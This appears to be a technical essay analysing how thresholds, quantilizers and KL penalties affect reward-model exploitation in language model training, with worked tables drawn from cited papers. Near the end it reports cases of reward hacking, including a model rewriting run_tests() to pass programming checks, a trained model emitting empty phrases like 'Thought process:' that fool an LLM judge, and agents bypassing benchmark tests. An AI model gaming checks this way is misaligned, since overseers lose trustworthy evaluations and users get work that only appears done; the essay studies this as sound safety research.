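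An output can reach a high score through high quality, a large error, or both. If errors are normally distributed, each additional unit of error lowers the probability by a larger factor, so a very high score most likely reflects both, and better outputs are much more likely to pass the threshold. If errors are heavy-tailed, a large error *t* is almost as likely as an error of *t* − 1. Being one unit better then barely improves an output's chance of passing, so good and bad outputs pass at nearly the same rate.

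If the true reward and the error are independent and standard normal, then on average half of any proxy reward is true reward and half is error. The top 10% of outputs have an average proxy reward of 2.48 and an average true reward of 1.24. For the top 0.1%, the averages are 4.76 and 2.38. Raising the threshold therefore increases both the average overestimate and the average true reward.

A simpler case shows how the tail affects the exploit share. Suppose 10% of outputs are good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are worthless, with a true reward of 0. A good output passes if its error is at least *t* − 1 and a worthless one if its error is at least *t*, so good outputs pass at F̄(t − 1)/F̄(t) times the rate of worthless ones. The table gives the share of good outputs among those accepted under three error distributions: a standard normal, one whose tail shrinks by a factor of *e* per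 unit, and one whose tail shrinks as 1/x³.

| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 23% | 47% |
| 3 | 65% | 23% | 27% |
| 4 | 83% | 23% | 21% |
| 6 | 97% | 23% | 16% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 23% | 13% |

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) proves that whenever the true reward has an upper limit, its average depends on how the errors are distributed. As scores become extreme, the average true reward approaches its maximum under normal errors, a plateau under exponential tails, and the base average under power-law tails.

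Thresholds work better in the heavy-tailed column than the theorem's name suggests. The theorem describes a threshold that keeps rising, while a satisficing objective is meant to stop. A threshold of 2 raises the good share from 10% to 47%, and all the damage comes from going higher, but the proxy scores alone aren't enough to determine where to stop. In the normal column, a high threshold is safe but takes a great deal of sampling to meet, since only about one output in 34 million reaches 6.

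Independence also ensures that accepted outputs are never worse on average than the base model's. For any fixed error *x*, an output passes only if its true reward is at least *t* − *x*, and a minimum requirement can't lower the average. "Catastrophic" here means that selection fails to raise the average true reward, not that it lowers it. Selection can lower it in the three-class example because the large errors fall only on worthless outputs.

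### Why a KL penalty can fail where a cap holds

Heavy tails are a more serious problem for a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose the probability that a base output scores above *x* is 1/x³. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000, and these outputs average 1,500. A model that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, gains about 15 points of average proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. If it instead produces outputs scoring above a million, it needs only one in 100,000 for the same gain, and its KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL divergence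 this small hardly affects it.

This problem affects satisficing objectives that apply to averages. If a developer asks for an average proxy reward 15 points above the base model's and otherwise minimizes KL divergence, models of this kind are the best solutions. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about any objective in which the benefit of a higher average levels off, because once there is little more reward to gain, a model can improve its score mainly by reducing the KL divergence. A threshold on each output avoids this, because a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing can't have a heavy tail.

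However, limiting rewards discards information about extreme outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose rewards have a ceiling and a floor. It would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. A pass-or-fail reward discards even more information.

The construction also fails if there is a cap on how much more likely any output can become. The model in the example makes its extreme outputs ten million times more likely. KL divergence includes only the logarithm of that factor, about 16, weighted by the 1% of outputs that are extreme. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 limits the factor to ten, so the same outputs can add at most 0.000015 to the average.

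There is a continuous range of rules between the two. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied limits on the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an order α. As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest factor, which is what a quantilizer caps. For α above 1, the best distribution (except when the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring outputs) gives nothing to outputs at or below some threshold *t* and weights the others by

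π₀(y) × (r(y) − t)^(1/(α − 1)).

With α = 2, the ratio of an output's weight to its base probability rises linearly with its score above *t*. As α increases, the exponent shrinks toward zero and the weights approach those of the base-weighted rule, which treats all accepted outputs alike. That rule is therefore the limit of penalizing large increases in probability more and more strictly.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the gold standard. They raised the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking but makes extreme scores far more extreme. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed. With penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and then leveled off. A quantilizer's output distribution would have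 been the same at every power, because it depends only on the ranking.

### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, and the other scores looked roughly normal. They then used an automated attack to search for sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring one was so unlikely under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and it would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

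Zhang, Li and colleagues likewise note that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails artificially. But they also trained a model to attack a reward model with token sequences that could be meaningless. With a KL penalty, this training made the upper tail of rewards heavier, and a separate reward model's score for the same outputs rose and then fell. Light tails on ordinary text therefore don't guarantee light tails on the outputs of a model trained to find high scores. This matters less for the base-weighted rule, which samples accepted outputs in their base proportions, than for rules that can concentrate on the high-scoring outputs such training finds.

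These measurements are puzzling because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause over-optimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier study may have had heavy-tailed errors.

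### When bad outputs attract larger errors

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the true reward and the error are independent. In the case the paper calls benign, the two are jointly normal. Raising the threshold then lowers the true reward only if the proxy is negatively correlated with the true reward overall, which a developer would notice by grading a sample of ordinary outputs. In another case, the true reward can't go below zero, and the error is heavy-tailed with a distribution that depends on the true reward. The average true reward at extreme scores then falls to zero, its lowest possible value, so selection can do worse than no selection.

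Dependence can be harmful even without heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) compares the highest scores among correct answers with the highest among incorrect ones. If both sets of scores are normal, then as more answers are sampled, the top score eventually comes from the set with the larger spread, even if that set's average is lower.

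The same comparison applies to a threshold. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. The reward model's scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong answers.

| Threshold | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
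| 1 | 50% | 25% | 66% |
| 2 | 16% | 9.1% | 63% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 0.38% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.043% | 7% |

A threshold of 1 works better than accepting every answer, a threshold of 3 makes no difference, and higher thresholds do worse. A reward model may plausibly judge bad answers less consistently than good ones, because answers can be bad in many ways, some of which may be missing from its training data.

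Gui and colleagues proved that if errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on the true reward, the outputs with the most extreme scores come from whichever level of true reward has the widest errors. In one of their simulations where this caused the true reward to fall, the proxy still ranked outputs correctly 83% of the time. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that the outputs above a high threshold are good.

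Making a reward model more accurate can lower the true reward of the outputs it scores highest. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the model's errors are normally distributed for outputs with true reward between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. The model scores the best outputs accurately, so the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward above the threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because outputs near the top of the noisy range need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. The average is bounded in either case, but it would grow without limit if errors were equally large for all outputs.

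Gui and colleagues' central measurement, the tail excess, is the average true reward of a prompt's top slice of outputs, ranked by proxy reward, minus the average true reward of all its outputs. This is how much average true reward the base-weighted rule, a quantilizer, gains over the base model. If it is negative, the quantilizer does worse than no selection.

In one of Gui and colleagues' mathematics tests, a language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems, and several reward models scored them. When one reward model, Tulu, was given both the question and the answer, the 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. When it was given only the answer, they were correct 3.1 points less often than average. This failure disappeared when the researchers kept the usual layout and masked the question, so the unusual input format seems to have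 contributed to it.

In a broader test of 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, such failures were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. This is encouraging for thresholds, but the test used only 32 answers per prompt, so it provides little evidence about scores that occur less than about 3% of the time.

### Telling excellent answers from great ones

Errors can also affect the order of outputs that all deserve to pass. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) argues that these errors matter most in training. Its mathematical model assumes that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base model and that the reward model only rearranges them. Training with a KL penalty then gives an output with proxy reward *u* a weight proportional to exp(λu). Misjudging the top outputs therefore matters a great deal, while misjudging the bottom ones hardly matters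 because they get almost no weight. In the paper's calculations, a reward model that correctly ranks only the best 10% of outputs soon comes close to the ideal result as the KL divergence grows.

A base-weighted rule deliberately ignores the order of the outputs it accepts. The table shows how much true reward this loses in the same model. It compares the average true reward under a KL penalty with the average under a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. λ is about 27, so that both have a KL divergence of 2.3 nats.

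| Error in the reward model | KL penalty | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.963 | 0.950 |
| Reverses the order of the best 10% | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Swaps the best 1% with the worst 1% | 0.727 | 0.851 |

With a perfect reward model, ignoring the order loses 0.013. When the order at the top is reversed, ignoring it gains 0.025, because the quantilizer still accepts the same outputs. The claim that errors at the top matter most therefore holds for methods that use the ranking there. For a base-weighted rule, the errors that matter are those that let a bad output pass or keep a good one out. Both methods do worse in the last row, which has errors of this kind, although exploits make up only 10% of the quantilizer's outputs and 24% of the other model's.

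Zhang, Wang and colleagues scored answers with rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no requirements for a good answer to a particular prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller model checked answers against them. To improve a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two answers and added requirements that distinguished them. The answers came from a "good" model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a "great" one (Gemini 2.5 Pro) or, in the most varied set, several strong models. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each rubric's scores. The win rates below are against a stronger version of that model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Accuracy is how often the rubric preferred the same answer as the judge, counting ties as errors.

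| Rubric refined with | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Accuracy on stronger answers | Accuracy on weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and varied pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

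Comparing great answers helped more than comparing good ones and delayed over-optimization in longer training runs. Win rates did not track accuracy exactly, since the rubrics with the highest win rates were slightly less accurate on stronger answers than those in the row above. Using GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results keeps the comparison between rubrics clean, but makes it less certain that people would agree with the judgments.

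These results can support either side. Even the best rubrics agreed with the judge on fewer than half of the pairs of stronger answers, partly because of ties, so a rule that ignores such a ranking loses little reliable information. But the gains in win rate show that better information about strong answers was available and useful. In one medical example, two answers tied until the refined rubric required a mention of urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one included. A threshold set at the original tied score would have accepted both answers, even though the difference could matter a good deal to a patient.

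A developer could use the better rubric to decide which answers pass without ranking those that do. An answer without the imaging advice would then fail if the threshold were high enough. Better information about strong answers therefore also helps a satisficing objective, but only where it changes which answers pass.

### Rare exploits and common ones

Weighting outputs by their probability under the base model makes exploits rare only if the base model rarely writes them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* illustrates this with a toy model that has five possible outputs and two reward models. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one.

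| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base model's average true reward is 0.31. The paper applies best-of-*n* and an exact KL-penalized optimum to each proxy. Under proxy A, the true reward peaks at about 0.68 with best-of-*n* and 0.67 with the KL penalty, and then falls. Under proxy B, both methods lower it from the start. Even best-of-2, the mildest form of best-of-*n* selection, lowers it to 0.18, because output *a* is selected whenever either draw produces it.

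The paper does not test thresholds, but its numbers are enough to work out the results.

| Threshold | A, base-weighted | A, equal-count | B, base-weighted | B, equal-count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With proxy A and a threshold of 0.8, the base-weighted rule beats the best result of either method in the paper. Outputs *d* and *e* pass, but *c* is four times as common as both together. With proxy B, the same rule and threshold do worse than the base model, because three quarters of the accepted probability belongs to the worthless output *a*. No threshold gives a noticeable improvement. The quantilizer's bound still holds, but it only limits how much more common *a* can become, and *a* already makes up half of the base model's outputs.

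The equal-count rule reverses the comparison. It does worse with proxy A because it gives the rare bad outputs as much probability as the good one, and better with proxy B at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 because it reduces the probability of the common bad output. The advantage with proxy B would disappear if *a* stood for many paraphrases of one answer.

A small KL divergence from the base model also doesn't mean a rule is harmless. At a threshold of 0.8, the harmful base-weighted rule for proxy B has a divergence of 0.42 nats, compared with 1.6 nats for the helpful base-weighted rule for proxy A.

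Common errors may be the more realistic worry for language models. Base models routinely write the confident, long-winded or flattering answers that reward models tend to overrate. An exploit that needs only a change of vocabulary is also unlikely to be rare. The paper also reports that in a working system, a prompt change raised an automated judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt got the model to use vocabulary the judge favored but did not make it more precise at identifying defects.

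Common errors are at least easier to find. Someone grading ten of the base model's outputs would see the worthless output *a* five times on average, and could compare those grades with proxy B's scores. Finding proxy A's error on output *e* would take about 200 outputs on average.

### Which error patterns favor which position

Thresholds are most likely to curb exploitation when overrated outputs are rare in the base distribution and good ones are reasonably common, as with proxy A. In that case, neither the size of the errors nor a bad ranking among good outputs matters. A moderate threshold also helps when errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality.

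When a satisficing rule weights outputs by their probability under the base model, it spreads reward exploitation if the base model often writes outputs that the reward model overrates, or if the threshold is high and bad outputs get more erratic scores than good ones. When the rule weights all outputs above the threshold equally, it spreads exploitation even if the base model rarely writes exploits, provided there are many distinct ones.

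An upper limit on scores helps when quality rises with the score and then falls. Accepting only scores from 0.75 to 0.85 would select output *c* under both proxies above, for a true reward of 0.9. However, the developer would have to know the score at which quality starts to fall.

Developers can find out which case they are in by having people grade random samples from the base model and the accepted set for each kind of task. If the accepted outputs are no better, the threshold is not helping. Gui and colleagues warn that a finite sample cannot show what happens at scores too rare to appear in it. The quantilizer's bound at least limits how often users would receive outputs with such scores.

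## What happens when language models are trained toward a threshold

The exploit shares calculated so far assume that outputs follow the chosen rule exactly. Repeated sampling from the base model satisfies this assumption for the base-weighted rule, but it can take many draws per answer. Training avoids the extra draws by changing the model so that its first draw usually passes. However, two models with the same pass rate can spread their outputs very differently, so their exploit shares can differ.

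### Five outputs, three of which pass

Under a flat pass/fail reward, only the KL penalty favors producing the full range of passing outputs over repeating a single one. As the penalty weakens, the exact solution approaches the base-weighted rule, which samples passing outputs in proportion to their probability under the base model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this distribution the filtered model and argues that problems start when training can't reach it and ends up at a different distribution.

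Dymetman illustrates this with a base model that has five possible outputs, the first three of which pass. The table compares the base-weighted rule with three other distributions. The KL divergences follow from the example's probabilities.

| Distribution | Outputs 1 / 2 / 3 (pass) | Outputs 4 / 5 (fail) | Pass rate | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 / 22 / 18% | 25 / 25% | 50% | 0 |
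| Base-weighted rule | 20 / 44 / 36% | 0 / 0% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Near miss | 18.6 / 40.9 / 33.5% | 2.8 / 4.2% | 93% | 0.44 |
| Lopsided | 5 / 5 / 88% | 1 / 1% | 98% | 1.22 |
| Single output | 100 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

Training maximizes the pass rate minus 1/λ times the KL divergence. With λ = 10, the base-weighted rule scores 0.93, the near miss 0.89, the lopsided distribution 0.86 and the single output 0.77. With λ = 100, the base-weighted rule still scores highest at 0.99, but the others reverse order, with the single output at 0.98, the lopsided distribution at 0.97 and the near miss at 0.93. If training can't reach the base-weighted rule, a weak KL penalty therefore favors the distributions least like it, because a few points of pass rate outweigh any loss of variety.

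This could greatly raise or lower the share of exploits. If output 3 is an exploit, it makes up 36% of outputs under the base-weighted rule, 88% under the lopsided distribution and 0% when the model always gives the same single output. If output 1 is the exploit instead, the shares are 20%, 5% and 100%.

### Collapse in a model that can't represent the target

Dymetman tested the mechanism on a model small enough for exact calculation. It writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass, and the base model writes a passing sequence about 35% of the time. The trained model is a bigram model, which sees only the previous token. It can't see the first token when it chooses the last, so it can pass reliably only by repeating itself.

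With λ = 5, the three sequences that repeat a single token made up 97% of the model's outputs. With λ = 10, one sequence made up 97%, and with λ = 100 it made up 99.6%. The base-weighted rule would have given about half its probability to the six passing sequences that contain more than one distinct token. Dymetman measured the distance from this rule as the share of probability that would have to move to match it. The distance was about 0.67 for the collapsed model, although a bigram model can get as close as 0.37.

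Dymetman also found the bigram model that best covers the base-weighted distribution, as measured by KL divergence in the opposite direction (from the target to the model). This model passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. A developer limited to bigram models therefore has to choose between a high pass rate and good variety.

Real language models are far more flexible than bigram models, though Dymetman cites proofs that some simple pass/fail rules produce targets that no standard language model can match exactly. Even a model flexible enough to represent its target may not reach it through training. When Dymetman let the small model use both earlier tokens, it could represent the base-weighted rule perfectly, but training with a weak penalty still led to collapse. The pass rate rose so steeply at the start that the model settled on a few outputs before it could approach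 the target. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the problem.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) instead train directly toward the base-weighted distribution. Their method uses a family of divergences, so the developer can choose how much to favor covering all correct answers over concentrating on a few. On a benchmark of theorems in the proof language Lean, it achieved higher coverage than any earlier method they compared. Because a formal checker verifies the proofs, the result concerns variety among correct answers and provides little evidence about exploits.

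### A moderate penalty

A developer can also avoid collapse by keeping the penalty moderate and accepting some failures. If *p* is the base model's pass rate, Dymetman shows that the exact solution has a pass rate of

*p*e^λ / (1 − *p* + *p*e^λ).

A base model that passes 10% of the time needs λ ≈ 4.4 to pass 90% of the time, while one that passes 50% of the time needs only λ ≈ 2.2. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing the target pass rate and calculating λ from it.

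A fixed λ also limits exploitation on hard prompts, because no output can become more than e^λ times as likely as under the base model. This cap has the same form as the quantilizer's 1/*q*. With λ = 4.4 the cap is 81, so exploits with a base probability of 0.1% can't exceed 8.1% of outputs. The table applies this to the increasingly hard prompts used earlier.

| Base probability of good outputs | Pass rate | Exploit share | Average true reward | True reward if every output must pass |
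|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.099 | 90% | 0.9% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 47% | 4.3% | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 14% | 7.0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.0001 | 8% | 7.4% | 0.37 | 0.07 |

On the hardest prompt, the penalized model mostly gives ordinary answers, while the strict rule produces exploits 91% of the time. The strict rule does better on easier prompts. A developer who raises λ until hard prompts also meet the threshold would lose the penalized model's protection against exploits on those prompts.

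Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give a different argument for a flat reward. They prove that if the reward has to stay between 0 and some limit *B*, the best one a developer can use gives *B* to every output above a threshold and 0 to every output below. In their example, a base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Training on those values with a penalty weight of 1 raises the neutral share to 23%. Training on rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises it to 69%.

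The proof treats the learned reward as the user's real preference. The best threshold equals the trained model's average score, so it rises as *B* grows relative to the penalty. In the three-class example, the threshold stays below 0.8, and good outputs pass, as long as no output can become more than 1,800 times as likely relative to the rejected ones. Above that factor, only exploits pass, and at a factor of 10,000 they make up 91% of outputs. A flat reward is the most efficient way to raise the proxy reward under a limit, but it curbs exploitation only while the limit is tight. Wang and colleagues use the limit to that end and report that it reduced reward hacking in their experiments.

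*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a softer version of a threshold, in which the reward rises quickly at first and then levels off. Its method subtracts the score of a reference model's answer from each answer's score and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve. Raising an already high score then adds only a little reward, but it still adds some, so the objective is not strictly satisficing.

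### How a small lead grows

Dymetman's examples start from a KL penalty, but some developers train without one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze that case. An output's advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. Under idealized training, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outputs *i* and *j* changes at the rate

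P(i) × (advantage of *i*) − P(j) × (advantage of *j*).

Suppose a model produces two passing outputs with probabilities of 6% and 4%, and all its other outputs fail. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward is 0.1, so both passing outputs have an advantage of 0.9. The first output's lead still grows, at a rate of 0.9 × (0.06 − 0.04) = 0.018, because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. As the lead widens, it also grows faster.

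Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, even with a KL penalty. That seems too strong, since at the exact optimum with a penalty, the outputs that pass keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the base model. The growth also slows as the pass rate approaches 100%, because passing outputs are then barely better than average. If the two outputs reach 60% and 39%, with 1% still failing, the growth rate is only 0.002.

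When the growth continues, it favors the most common single output, which may not belong to the most common kind. Suppose the good outputs in the three-class example are 1,000 different answers, each with a base probability of 0.0099%, and every exploit is the same short phrase, with a base probability of 0.1%. The phrase makes up only 1% of the accepted probability, but it is ten times as common as any single good answer, so in the idealized model, training without a penalty would favor the exploit. A real language model applies what it learns from one answer to similar ones, so good answers would reinforce one another to some extent, but a stock phrase still has an advantage over honest answers that differ every time.

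*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports an experiment in which a 72-billion-parameter language model judged whether another model's answers matched a reference solution during training. The model in training ended up writing only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them, and the judge kept marking these as correct.

### Rewarding unlikely answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target distribution itself often causes mode collapse. In the exact solution, answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the base model, so a correct answer that was 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer, however weak the KL penalty. They see this as a defect because it never promotes rare correct answers. The same property is the base-weighted rule's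 main protection against exploits.

Unequal rewards can reduce variety even more. If two answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a penalty weight of 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other.

Their remedy, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every answer that passes the threshold. Write β for the penalty weight, which is 1/λ. Among the sampled answers that pass, MARA picks the one with the highest base probability as the anchor, *z*. An answer below the threshold keeps its reward, and an answer *y* at or above the threshold gets

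r(z) + β(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)).

The exact solution weights each answer by π₀(y) × exp(reward/β). Substituting the new reward gives

π₀(y) × exp(r(z)/β) × π₀(z)/π₀(y) = π₀(z) × exp(r(z)/β).

The base probability of *y* cancels and its original score no longer appears, so every answer above the threshold has the same target probability. This is the equal-count rule. Answers below the threshold keep their usual weights.

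Suppose a pass is worth 1, β = 0.01, and an accepted answer is 200 nats less likely than the anchor, which means the base model writes it about 7 × 10⁸⁶ times less often. MARA adds 0.01 × 200 = 2.0 to the answer's reward, raising it to 3. Making the answer as common as the anchor would also increase the KL penalty by 2.0, so the bonus exactly cancels the penalty that kept the answer rare.

An ordinary answer can produce such a gap just by being longer. If each token lowers the log-probability by half a nat on average, an accepted answer 400 tokens longer than the anchor has a log-probability 200 nats lower. MARA's bonus therefore tends to favor longer answers, which many reward models already score too highly.

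Much smaller bonuses can matter too. In the earlier counting example, with 1,000 good outputs and 9,000 exploits, each exploit is 6.8 nats less likely than a good output. A bonus of 0.07 is enough to raise the exploits' share of the target from 1% to 90%.

The target may be unreachable in practice, because a model receives the bonus only for answers it writes. Training will not happen to find a particular answer that the base model writes once in 10⁸⁶ tries. But it can reach unusual answers gradually if each step makes slightly stranger ones more likely.

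### What MARA did to variety and quality

GX-Chen and colleagues first asked a 3-billion-parameter language model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. In all but one run, ordinary training left the model giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both about equally often. Some ordinary runs ended on 2, which suggests that chance early in training also affects the result, since the exact solution would have kept the preference for 1.

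They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 user prompts, using a 4-billion-parameter reward model. MARA took its threshold from the top scores in each batch. They ran MARA with the usual KL penalty and with one that reverses the direction of the divergence. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, reinforcement-learning algorithms that compare each answer with others sampled for the same prompt. A second, 27-billion-parameter reward model scored answers to a separate set of creative prompts.

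| Method | Training reward | Second model's reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.166 ± 0.076 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.317 ± 0.102 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 ± 0.100 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.451 ± 0.103 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed KL | 15.33 | 1.604 ± 0.113 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The MARA models' gain in training reward was 3% to 5% smaller than RLOO's, but the second reward model scored them higher than RLOO. If the standard errors are independent, that lead is about 1.2 standard errors with the usual penalty and 2.1 with the reversed one, so only the second is reasonably clear. The MARA models also produced more distinct kinds of answer, but their semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers' meanings are, was no higher than GRPO's and lower than the base model's.

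The second reward model is a check on exploits that depend on a quirk of the first, and its scores rose. They would probably have stayed flat or fallen if training had mainly found phrases that only the first one scores too highly. The rise is therefore evidence against the worst case, in which training toward a uniform target makes a model produce nonsense that happens to score well.

It is much weaker evidence about exploits that work on both models. Both come from the same developer, Skywork, and may share flaws, such as scoring long answers too highly. GX-Chen and colleagues' results don't include answer length, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from MARA's bonus for longer text.

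The average score can also rise while exploits become a larger share of outputs. In the three-class example, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 raises the average true reward from 0.44 to 0.72 while exploits go from 0.1% of outputs to 10%. Estimating the exploit share therefore requires counting the individual answers that the first reward model accepts and a trusted judge rejects. The published averages don't provide this count, and they can't be compared to estimate it because the two reward models scored answers to different prompts.

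GX-Chen and colleagues also used MARA to design drug molecules. Given 10,000 evaluations, MARA found an average of 6,834 distinct molecules scoring above 0.8 in one task, while a standard method found 6,569. In a second task, MARA averaged 5,635 and the standard method 5,433, but under a different setting MARA found fewer, 5,353 compared with 5,544. The score came from computer estimates of binding, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. The same score determined which molecules counted as successes, so a molecule that exploited the binding estimate would have counted as one.

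### Sampling in proportion to reward

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by how often the model currently produces it. An outcome that is twice as common then earns half as much each time, which offsets its being sampled more often. Training converges to a distribution where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. With a pass/fail reward, every passing outcome ends up equally likely, as with MARA.

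Without a threshold, proportional sampling does little to discourage bad outcomes. If the three classes in the running example count as three outcomes, their probabilities become 18% for ordinary outputs, 36% for good ones and 45% for exploits. The average true reward is then 0.36, lower than the base model's 0.44. With a threshold of 0.7 and a flat reward above it, good outputs and exploits each get half the probability, for an average of 0.40. The results depend heavily on what counts as one outcome. If an outcome is the final answer to a mathematics problem, rewordings of the same solution no longer count separately, which removes part of the counting problem.

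*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to outcomes that never repeat exactly by dividing each reward by a measure of how many similar outcomes are in the same batch. In one test, an agent moved around a square with four equally high peaks of reward. GRPO sent it to a single peak every time, while the scaled version sent it to each of the four peaks between 24% and 26% of the time. GRPO had a higher average reward, 6.96 compared with 4.59, because its agent stayed close to the top of its peak.

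Suppose one of those peaks were an exploit. If GRPO collapsed onto a peak at random, a quarter of its runs would produce only exploits and the rest would produce none, while the scaled version would produce about 25% exploits in every run. The average exploit rate would be the same, but the scaled version's rate would be predictable from run to run. The averages would differ if GRPO tended to collapse onto exploits or to avoid them.

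### Tests that only pass or fail

Programming tests, which act as thresholds, offer some evidence about what training favors.

*Steering RL Training* describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a small language model, learned to solve programming problems. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but did not mention that the model could replace it with its own version. Before training, the model exploited this loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It learned to exploit the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 training steps, and after training it did so in about 79% of its answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function.

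Those starting numbers are close to those in the three-class example. If honest solutions had passed 10% of the time, the base-weighted rule would have returned exploits about 1% of the time, far below 79%. Training toward a threshold didn't preserve the base model's proportions here. Among the exploits, some replacement functions returned immediately, some checked only a few hard-coded cases, and others printed results without checking them.

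Hardened tests can block this kind of exploit. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, found that agents submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the tests in 10.2% of 1,300 runs, and that none of these submissions earned any reward. The audit could only find bypasses that left traces, so others may have succeeded undetected. The benchmark also evaluated finished agents and did not train them against its tests.

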